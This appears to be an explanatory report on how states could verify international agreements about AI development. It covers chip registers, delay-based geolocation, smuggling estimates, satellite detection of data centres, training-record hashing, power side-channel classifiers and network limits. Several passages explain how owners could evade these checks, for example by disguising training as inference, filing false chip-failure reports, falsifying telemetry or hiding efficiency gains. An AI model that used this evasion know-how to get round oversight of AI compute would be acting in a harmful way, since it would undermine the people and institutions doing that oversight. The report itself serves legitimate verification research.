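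Memory limits Huawei's chip output more than anything else. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory is 73 times Huawei's in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its own 2028 supply, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. A verifier who counted chips only at TSMC would therefore cover nearly all current production but miss the chips China makes for itself.

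### How many chips a training run needs

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, so each chip contributes

4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

A training run of 10^27 FLOP then needs about 290,000 chips. Including servers and cooling, each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the run draws about 400 megawatts (MW). A run of 10^25 FLOP needs 2,900 chips and 4 MW.

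The B300 is about two and a half times as fast as the H100 and can draw 1.4 kilowatts by itself. To estimate a whole site's power draw, Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies the power of the chips by about 1.74 for the rest of the computing equipment, and then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other losses. The result is 2.9 to 3.4 kilowatts for each B300.

| Chip | Useful operations a second | For 10^27 FLOP in 100 days | For 10^25 FLOP in 100 days |
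|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers | 4 × 10^14 | 290,000 chips, 400 MW | 2,900 chips, 4 MW |
| B300, 16-bit numbers | 10^15 | 116,000 chips, 340–400 MW | 1,160 chips, 3.4–4 MW |
| B300, 8-bit numbers | 2 × 10^15 | 58,000 chips, 170–200 MW | 580 chips, 1.7–2 MW |

Using the newer chip cuts the number of chips by 60% but the power by only about a fifth, given that the H100s would draw 420 to 490 MW with Epoch's overheads. Switching to 8-bit numbers helps more, and Epoch believes most leading training runs already use them. The last row is therefore probably closest to current practice, although it assumes the chips still reach 40% of their peak speed.

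A developer that spreads training over 200 days needs half as many chips and half as much power. By these figures, Huawei's 2026 output would also be about enough for one run of 10^27 FLOP, even though it is only 1 or 2% of the American total.

### A register of chips

States could keep accounts of AI chips much as the IAEA keeps accounts of uranium:

1. The maker gives each chip a serial number and a secret digital key, and enters the number in a register.
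2. The seller and the buyer both report every transfer, and the register's staff match the two reports.
3. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.
4. When a chip fails, the owner hands it over for destruction, and only then do the staff write it off.

An appendix to Baker's study of nuclear verification sketches accounts of this kind. It separates three ways of cheating: getting chips to undeclared places, running them there, and tampering with chips at known sites.

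The balance works as it does for plutonium, except that inspectors can count chips, so they don't have to allow for measurement error. A gap of 50 chips means that 50 chips are missing or the records contain a mistake.

If one record in a thousand is wrong in a register of 10 million chips, 10,000 chips will seem to be missing. That many H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Owners could also hide working chips by reporting them as failed, much as a plutonium plant could hide material by overstating its waste. If an owner reported 5% of the 10 million chips as failed each year, and a tenth of those reports were false, it would gain 50,000 hidden working chips a year. Inspectors would therefore need to see the failed chips.

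Random checks work well against large diversions. If 290,000 of 10 million registered chips were missing, about 100 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, according to the sampling formula that inspectors use for nuclear stores. If only 2,900 were missing, it would take about 10,300 checks to have the same chance. That is a lot of work, though not impossible when a single rack holds 72 chips.

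Inspectors would also have to check that each chip was real. They could send it a random number and have it return the number signed with its secret key. Neither a dummy nor a different chip with a copied label could do this.

The hardest problem is the chips already sold. By January 2026, their combined computing power exceeded that of 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If the estimate of 6.89 million B300s is right, American companies will add the equivalent of about 17 million more H100s during the year. States could declare their chips, and a verifier could compare the total with the makers' sales records, but many owners have resold chips without telling the maker. Older chips may also lack the security features a register needs, and Baker and colleagues warn that insecure ones may have to be replaced.

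This problem shrinks as sales grow. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth continued and a register opened in January 2027, unregistered chips would make up about 18% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2028. If they all kept working, they would still be enough for more than 100 runs of 10^27 FLOP at once.

### Checking where a chip is

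A registered chip could still be in the wrong country. To check, a trusted server sends it a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ (total delay − processing time) × signal speed / 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip delay corresponds to a distance of at most 100 km. Part of the route might be a radio or laser link, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit to 150 km.

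If an owner says a chip is in Singapore, a server there can test the claim by timing the chip's reply. A reply from Hainan, the nearest large part of China, would take at least 13 milliseconds because the island is about 2,000 km away. If the reply arrives in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 450 km and cannot be in China. A reply after 30 milliseconds proves much less, since the chip might be in China, or it might be in Singapore and the data took a roundabout route.

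The method therefore gives a maximum distance rather than a position. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, but ordinary detours and queues add a millisecond or more, and each millisecond adds about 100 km of uncertainty. The check can usually distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border, or one building from another.

Adding delay only makes a chip seem farther away, so a smuggler gains nothing by passing the messages through a computer in Singapore. Copying the secret key out of the chip would defeat the check. An owner can also keep the chip off the internet, in which case the verifier gets no location and would have to send an inspector.

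Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. A smuggler would not choose to install it, so it helps with enforcement only if a law or sales contract requires it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress was close to passing such a law, the Chip Security Act, in December 2026. The Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way of telling whether exported AI chips have ended up in countries such as China. It is in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. The package includes two other export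 bills, one of which would block sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300.

As drafted, the Act allows inspections or statements by the companies themselves instead of location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

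*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and describes inspections only as "periodic". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues for random or short-notice inspections because owners can prepare for a visit they expect. The nuclear record supports this. Iraq moved its calutron parts while guards kept inspectors waiting at the gate, and a server is much easier to move than a calutron magnet.

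### How many chips have been smuggled

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. Nearly 300,000 of that comes from indictments and press investigations, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

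CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier made a lower estimate of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and CNAS did not convert its count into H100 equivalents. Both extrapolate from known cases, which may not be typical.

Investigators can also compare countries' trade statistics, much as the IAEA matches export and import reports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, since the buyers had more reason to mislead officials in Malaysia than in China. But customs offices often record imports by where they were made and exports by where they are going next, so servers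 shipped from Malaysia to China through a third country could produce the same gap.

In March 2026 American authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two colleagues. Prosecutors allege that they diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China through Taiwan and south-east Asia, using false documents and dummy equipment to get through audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. In another case that month, three people allegedly signed false statements about the destination of 750 servers worth about $170 million. At the usual eight chips each, those servers would have held 6,000 chips, twice as many as a 10^25 FLOP training run needs if it uses H100s.

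The largest open case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reports the indictment of Shuwei Shao, who heads a Chinese electronics company. The Jerusalem Post's *US accuses Chinese businessman of diverting Nvidia chips to China via Megaspeed* puts the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

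Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not tell two congressional committees how many chips the company had sold to Megaspeed, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republicans. Nvidia presumably has the figure in its sales records. With a register, officials could look up the figure themselves and compare it with the number of chips at Megaspeed's sites.

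Smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 44 days if someone gathered them in one place. The chips are spread among many buyers, but current export controls have still missed enough of them for the largest run in the table. A treaty would need much better records than export enforcement has had.

### What a satellite can see

Even chips that have left the records need a building, power and cooling. Epoch AI looks for three features that together set AI data centres apart from warehouses and factories:

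- cooling units with fans, on the roof or around the building
- rows of backup generators
- an electrical substation

Analysts can track land clearing and new roofs in free satellite images with ten-metre pixels. They need pixels of about 50 centimetres to recognise equipment, and 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit.

The fans allow an estimate of power. Epoch's analysts fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its number of fans. They then calculate

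IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is what the computing equipment draws. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, every fan 5.5 metres across. The model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. To get from power to chips, they divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server. They often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

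A comparison of sites shows that this last step matters a great deal. The final column assumes that the whole site works on one training run and that each H100's worth of chips does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Site | IT power | Computing power in H100s | H100s per MW | Days for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 | 26 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | 28 |
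| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 | 35 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 | 357 |

The American figures come from Epoch AI's list of the largest sites. A megawatt in Abilene supports about two and a half times as much computing as one at Horinger, where Huawei uses its own less efficient chips. An analyst who saw only the cooling equipment and guessed the wrong chip could misjudge a site's computing capacity by that factor.

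Satellite images can also show when a data centre is running in China, which publishes less about its sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a site in Inner Mongolia, dates when each building started running partly from coloured smears on the cooling fans. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so only a turning blade leaves a coloured smear. Water vapour above the cooling towers is another sign that the chips are running.

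Satellite images can also expose a false account. The developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this with a picture from 3 April, in which even the foundations were unfinished. In August, the frame was still only nearing completion.

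### How complete the tracking is

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the hub in November 2025 with 13 American sites. The hub covered 86 sites by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 96 by early December. Epoch estimates that the 96 sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. The share was 44% in September, so the hub's coverage grew only slightly faster than new construction.

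Epoch's analysts find most sites through company announcements, news and permits, and use satellites to confirm them. They have concentrated on large sites in the United States, where owners make little effort to hide them. The 46% coverage therefore doesn't measure what share of sites a determined search would detect. Such a search might find more than 46%, but a state that wanted to conceal a site would not publish permits or announce it.

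The errors are moderate once analysts have found a site. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its cooling model gave between 77 and 118% of it, and Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. The comparison makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the analysts had adjusted the model using the same figures. Some mistakes are larger, as when they first misidentified the type of cooling unit at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Standard Amazon data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

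The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are better for tracking construction than for finding unknown sites or monitoring work inside buildings. Baker and colleagues likewise list satellites only as a supplement to stronger checks.

### Which sites a verifier could find

A single site drawing the 170 to 400 MW needed for a 10^27 FLOP training run would be hard to hide. It would have large cooling equipment and would need either its own high-voltage connection or a power station. Grid operators plan for customers of that size years ahead and would see a heavy load day and night. Generating power on site would avoid the grid, but the generating equipment could be seen from the air. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the permits were for 15.

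Heat is useful for checking whether a known data centre is running, and drones with thermal cameras can help measure it. Heat is less useful for finding an unknown data centre, because steelworks and power stations are hot too. Grid data is most useful when the verifier can read the meters, but a state hiding a data centre can also withhold or falsify its electricity records.

Whether analysts can identify a data centre of about 10 to 100 MW depends on the building and on whether they have a lead. A new, purpose-built data centre may show the usual equipment, but one in an old factory or in a city block with other large power users may not. Epoch acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

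A 10^25 FLOP training run needs 2 to 4 MW, about as much as a large hospital. The chips would fit in part of an ordinary commercial building, and neither its roof nor its electricity bill would look unusual. A verifier would need chip records or a tip to find such a site.

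## Checking what AI chips are used for

A verifier who knows where every chip is may still not know what the chips are computing. Most proposals therefore begin with declarations, as nuclear safeguards do. The owner of a large data centre declares what its chips have done, and the verifier checks the declaration.

Baker and colleagues break the job into four claims, all of which have to be true:

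- The declared work took place as described.
- That work obeys the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

A state that wants to cheat will violate the claim that is hardest to check. If a verifier would catch 95% of violations of three of these claims but only 30% of violations of the fourth, a state that violates only the fourth has about a 30% chance of being caught. Chip registers and satellite images help only with the fourth claim.

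### Training records that match the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the scheme that several later proposals build on. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) It works like this:

1. From time to time, each chip takes a snapshot of the model weights it is working on and stores a hash of it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights.
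2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, with the code, the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read the stored hashes.
4. The developer shows which run produced each hash. The verifier checks that the weights in the record give the same hash, and re-runs parts of the training to see whether the declared code and data really lead to those weights.

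A hash that the developer cannot explain suggests an undeclared run. If the record passes verification, it also shows how much compute and what data the run used, so the verifier can check whether the run stayed within any limits on either.

The snapshots can be rare. Suppose 290,000 of the world's 10 million registered chips take part in a secret 100-day run, and each chip stores a snapshot at a random moment about once a year. About 24% of the chips in the run will store a snapshot during it. Inspectors would need to check about 430 chips for a 95% chance of finding such a snapshot, compared with about 100 if every chip in the run had stored one.

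### Re-running a sample

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier re-runs only randomly chosen segments, each running from one saved copy of the weights to the next. If a record has 10,000 segments and 5% of them are false, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including a false one. Re-running those 59 takes about 0.6% of the original computing. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, that would take 17 days on 1,000 trusted chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

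A developer might also invent a record that reproduces correctly but describes training that never happened. Baker and colleagues list tests that make this harder. The verifier can require random starting weights and a random data order, so that a forger can arrange less in advance. It can also check for sudden jumps between saved weights and for signs that the model has memorized its most recent training data. Researchers have done only limited experiments with these tests. A random data order also doesn't suit some reinforcement learning, in which a model generates new training data as it learns.

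Even an honest developer may be unable to reproduce its own results exactly. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and AI chips often add in whatever order is fastest. In September 2025, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave an open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on how many requests were processed together, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

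Exact reproduction looks achievable for a model that is answering users. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the random choices, re-running whole batches of requests and using whole-number arithmetic, which adds without rounding errors. Training is harder to reproduce exactly, but the verifier can allow small differences as long as cheating would cause larger ones. Cheating did cause larger differences in the few training experiments they cite.

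The re-running also needs a computer that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls "a tall order".

### Measuring power

Re-running a computation checks only work that the developer has declared. To find undeclared work in a known data centre, a verifier can measure the chips' activity from outside.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment on a single Nvidia H200 chip. A current sensor on the chip's power supply recorded 930 five-second traces, at 10 million readings a second, as the chip ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy, on models it had not been trained on. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated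 the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't have.

To simulate cheating, the researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways and recorded another 680 traces. They trained a more robust detector on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, holding out each disguise in turn. In three of the four tests, it still caught at least 99% of the training.

This is a good result, but it comes from one chip in a laboratory. If the 3% error rate also applied to honest inference, a single check of 10,000 chips serving customers would flag about 300. Repeated checks would help only if the errors were independent, and every check might flag a chip running an unusual but legal program. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, about the upper limit of human hearing, so a verifier might be able to use far cheaper sensors than the experiment's.

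Chips also report their own activity, so nothing needs to be installed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tested a classifier on these reports from 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 others. The researchers had disguised 59 of the training jobs as other work. They contrast their method with WAVE, by Xu and colleagues, which identified inference jobs with 87 to 93% accuracy but made the work take 13 to 54 times as long. A chip's owner may be able to falsify its reports, and the reports may also be imprecise. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Nvidia gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on its GA100 chip.

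More fundamentally, whether chips are being used for training or inference may be the wrong thing to check. A developer can use inference to generate training data, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as their methods converge. Most of the rules now under discussion also depend on what a model is learning, which this kind of power trace doesn't show.

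### Making the computing add up

Baker and colleagues would instead use the sensors to measure how long the chips were active. The verifier would then work out how long the declared work should have taken and look for a gap between the two.

If 32,000 chips complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, they run for about 69 million chip-hours. A declaration of 10^26 FLOP accounts for all of that time.

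But suppose the developer has secretly reached 50%. The declared work then takes only about 55 million chip-hours, and the remaining 14 million are enough for a hidden run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier could guard against this by assuming 50% for everyone, but then an honest developer at 40% could not account for a fifth of its chip-hours. Material unaccounted for at a plutonium plant poses much the same problem, except that the uncertainty there comes from measurement error instead of efficiency. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest developers become more efficient, which would narrow the gap.

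### Watching the network

A verifier can also record or restrict the data that chips exchange while they train a model together.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes and timestamps all data entering or leaving a data centre. The developer later has to show that its declared work matches the hashes. The design is schematic, and it does not determine whether the declared work was allowed.

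Recording traffic inside a data centre would reveal more but is much harder. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to store only random samples. Nobody yet has a complete method for showing from such samples that the chips ran only the declared program.

Restricting traffic is simpler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. Text answers are small enough to get through, but a training run spread over many such groups would have to exchange updates to the whole model. For a model with a trillion weights, one full exchange is about 2 terabytes, which would take more than two days over a link carrying 10 megabytes a second, and ordinary training needs many thousands of exchanges.

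Researchers are working on ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, partly for commercial reasons, so a limit that works now might not work in a few years. The verifier also needs to know what normal traffic looks like. *Summary* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that works on AI risk, suggests giving verifiers temporary access to sample work at each data centre so they can learn its usual patterns of power use and traffic.

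### The six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers of verification. Each layer is meant to cover all four claims by itself, so that the others still work if one fails.

| Layer | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code, data and weights a chip really used | Some exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
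| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running | More computing than the declared work needs | Engineers still have to develop the sensors, the trusted computers and some of the tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Close to ready |
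| Interviews with staff | Stories that don't agree | Close to ready, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret orders, tampering | Already in use in arms control |

The layers are not fully independent, so six that each caught half of all violations would together catch less than the 98% expected from independent layers. For example, a state that confined a secret project to a small, loyal team would weaken all three layers that rely on people.

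Large AI projects have usually involved too many people to keep secret. Meta named 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that every relevant employee regularly visit an office the verifier controls, each for the same length of time, so that the employer can't tell who has reported something. But as AI does more of the work of building AI, fewer people will know what a project is doing.

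Secure chips could also refuse to run banned work, which would stop violations rather than just reveal them, even in a hidden data centre. But whoever controls this mechanism could shut down another country's computers, so the designers of such systems want several parties to approve any shutdown. FlexHEG, a proposed family of devices that would watch a chip's traffic from inside a tamper-resistant case, is still at an early design stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

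### How to inspect a warhead without seeing it

All of these checks could expose secrets, and nuclear inspectors have long had a similar problem. Before a state gets credit for dismantling a warhead, inspectors would want to confirm that it is real. A detailed radiation measurement could confirm this, but it would also reveal the warhead's design.

One solution is an information barrier. A detector takes the full measurement inside a sealed system, a computer compares it with agreed thresholds, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. In August 2000 American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian officials at Los Alamos, using a classified plutonium component. It checked six properties, including whether the object contained more than a set mass of plutonium and whether that plutonium was weapons-grade.

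If the host built the box, it might show green whatever it measures, and if the inspector built it, it might secretly store the measurement. The two sides can reduce both risks by building several identical copies and choosing at random which one to use and which to take apart.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret at all. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a branch of cryptography in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector fires neutrons at the warhead, and a bank of detectors behind it counts how many get through. Before the test, the host loads each detector with a hidden starting count:

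starting count = N − count expected from a genuine warhead

Suppose N is 1,000 and a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector. The host starts that detector at a count of 700. If the warhead is genuine, this detector and all the others finish close to 1,000, and the inspector sees a blank image. If a fake lets 450 through, the detector finishes at 1,150, which is 150 too high, when random variation is only about 32.

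The host could try to cheat by loading starting counts that would make a fake warhead pass. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the suspect warhead and which on one already accepted as genuine. A set loaded for a fake has a 50% chance of being used on the genuine warhead, which reveals the cheating. After five rounds, the chance of escaping detection is about 3%.

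A team at Princeton demonstrated the idea in 2016 with blocks of steel and aluminium, and the detectors revealed changes in how the blocks were arranged. In 2018 a team at MIT used a related gamma-ray method to tell uranium stand-ins from fakes. Neither experiment used a real warhead, and no treaty has yet used such a method.

### What the AI version has to hide

An AI developer has to protect its code, data and weights. Users' conversations may also be private, and a military may want to hide even the purpose of its data centre's work. The verifier also has to keep its test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass.

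As with the warhead, the solution is to release very little information. A verdict of pass or fail is one bit, while a 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. However, Baker and colleagues note that a report of a few kilobytes would be far too small to contain the model's weights but might be enough to leak an algorithm.

They describe two ways of running the tests:

- **Confidential computing** is a security feature in some chips. Both sides supply encrypted material, the chip runs only a program they have agreed on, and a digital signature shows that the result came from that program. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools.
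- **A trusted cluster** is a small data centre with two sets of guards. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, so the developer can't rig the result. The developer controls what leaves the building, so the verifier can't take the model home.

Zero-knowledge proofs would in principle need neither kind of special hardware, but they are far too slow. Baker and colleagues calculate from published figures that proving one step of a 13-billion-weight model's output took 803 seconds on a chip that could normally produce 668 steps per second. The proof therefore took roughly 500,000 times as much computing as the step itself. It also still revealed the model's architecture.

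Warhead inspectors also have an easier question to answer, because they compare an object with a known warhead or with a short list of physical properties. Every large training run is different, so an AI verifier has no standard run for comparison and must analyse each run's code and data.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that industry's own tools will provide the secrecy that states demand in arms control. Baker is more hopeful, partly because states accepted foreign inspectors and their equipment close to sensitive nuclear sites.

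### Trust, old chips and cost

The chips may be untrustworthy. Security features in high-performance chips have a mixed record, and in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. The problem is worse between rival states, because the company that designed a chip may answer to the government under inspection.

Engineers often can't repair such flaws once a chip has left the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and by early 2026 the world had several times as much AI computing power as those chips provide. Shavit's scheme has the same weakness, because older chips would not store the snapshots it relies on.

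The main argument for separate devices is that owners could add power meters and some kinds of network tap to chips they already have. A meter is also much simpler than an AI chip, so the two sides could agree on an open design, watch each other build it and take random samples apart. With one meter for each rack of 72 chips, 10 million chips would need about 139,000 meters. One meter per chip would be more precise, but would mean making and installing 10 million of them.

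Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' requests and the model's answers for later checks would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model. Users' objections to the storage may be a bigger problem than its cost, so Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the data after a few days or keeping only a random sample.

### How long preparation would take

Baker and colleagues expect the three layers that rely on people to offer some assurance with "relatively little preparation". They think a state could probably get around the other three layers until there is substantial progress on the open technical problems, and they give no timeline for those layers.

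Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after "five years of serious effort". Their plan needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres and a neutral data centre that both sides have checked. They based the five-year estimate on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can split training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

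The serious effort has probably not begun. The experiments of 2026 made progress on one part of the problem, but *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an appeal for engineers to join the field, describes the field's technical demonstrations and research community as still in their "infant stages". Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for similar security hardware. The IAEA spends roughly ten times as much on nuclear verification every year. If states signed an agreement in 2027, they would have to rely mostly on chip counts, whistleblowers, interviews and spies.
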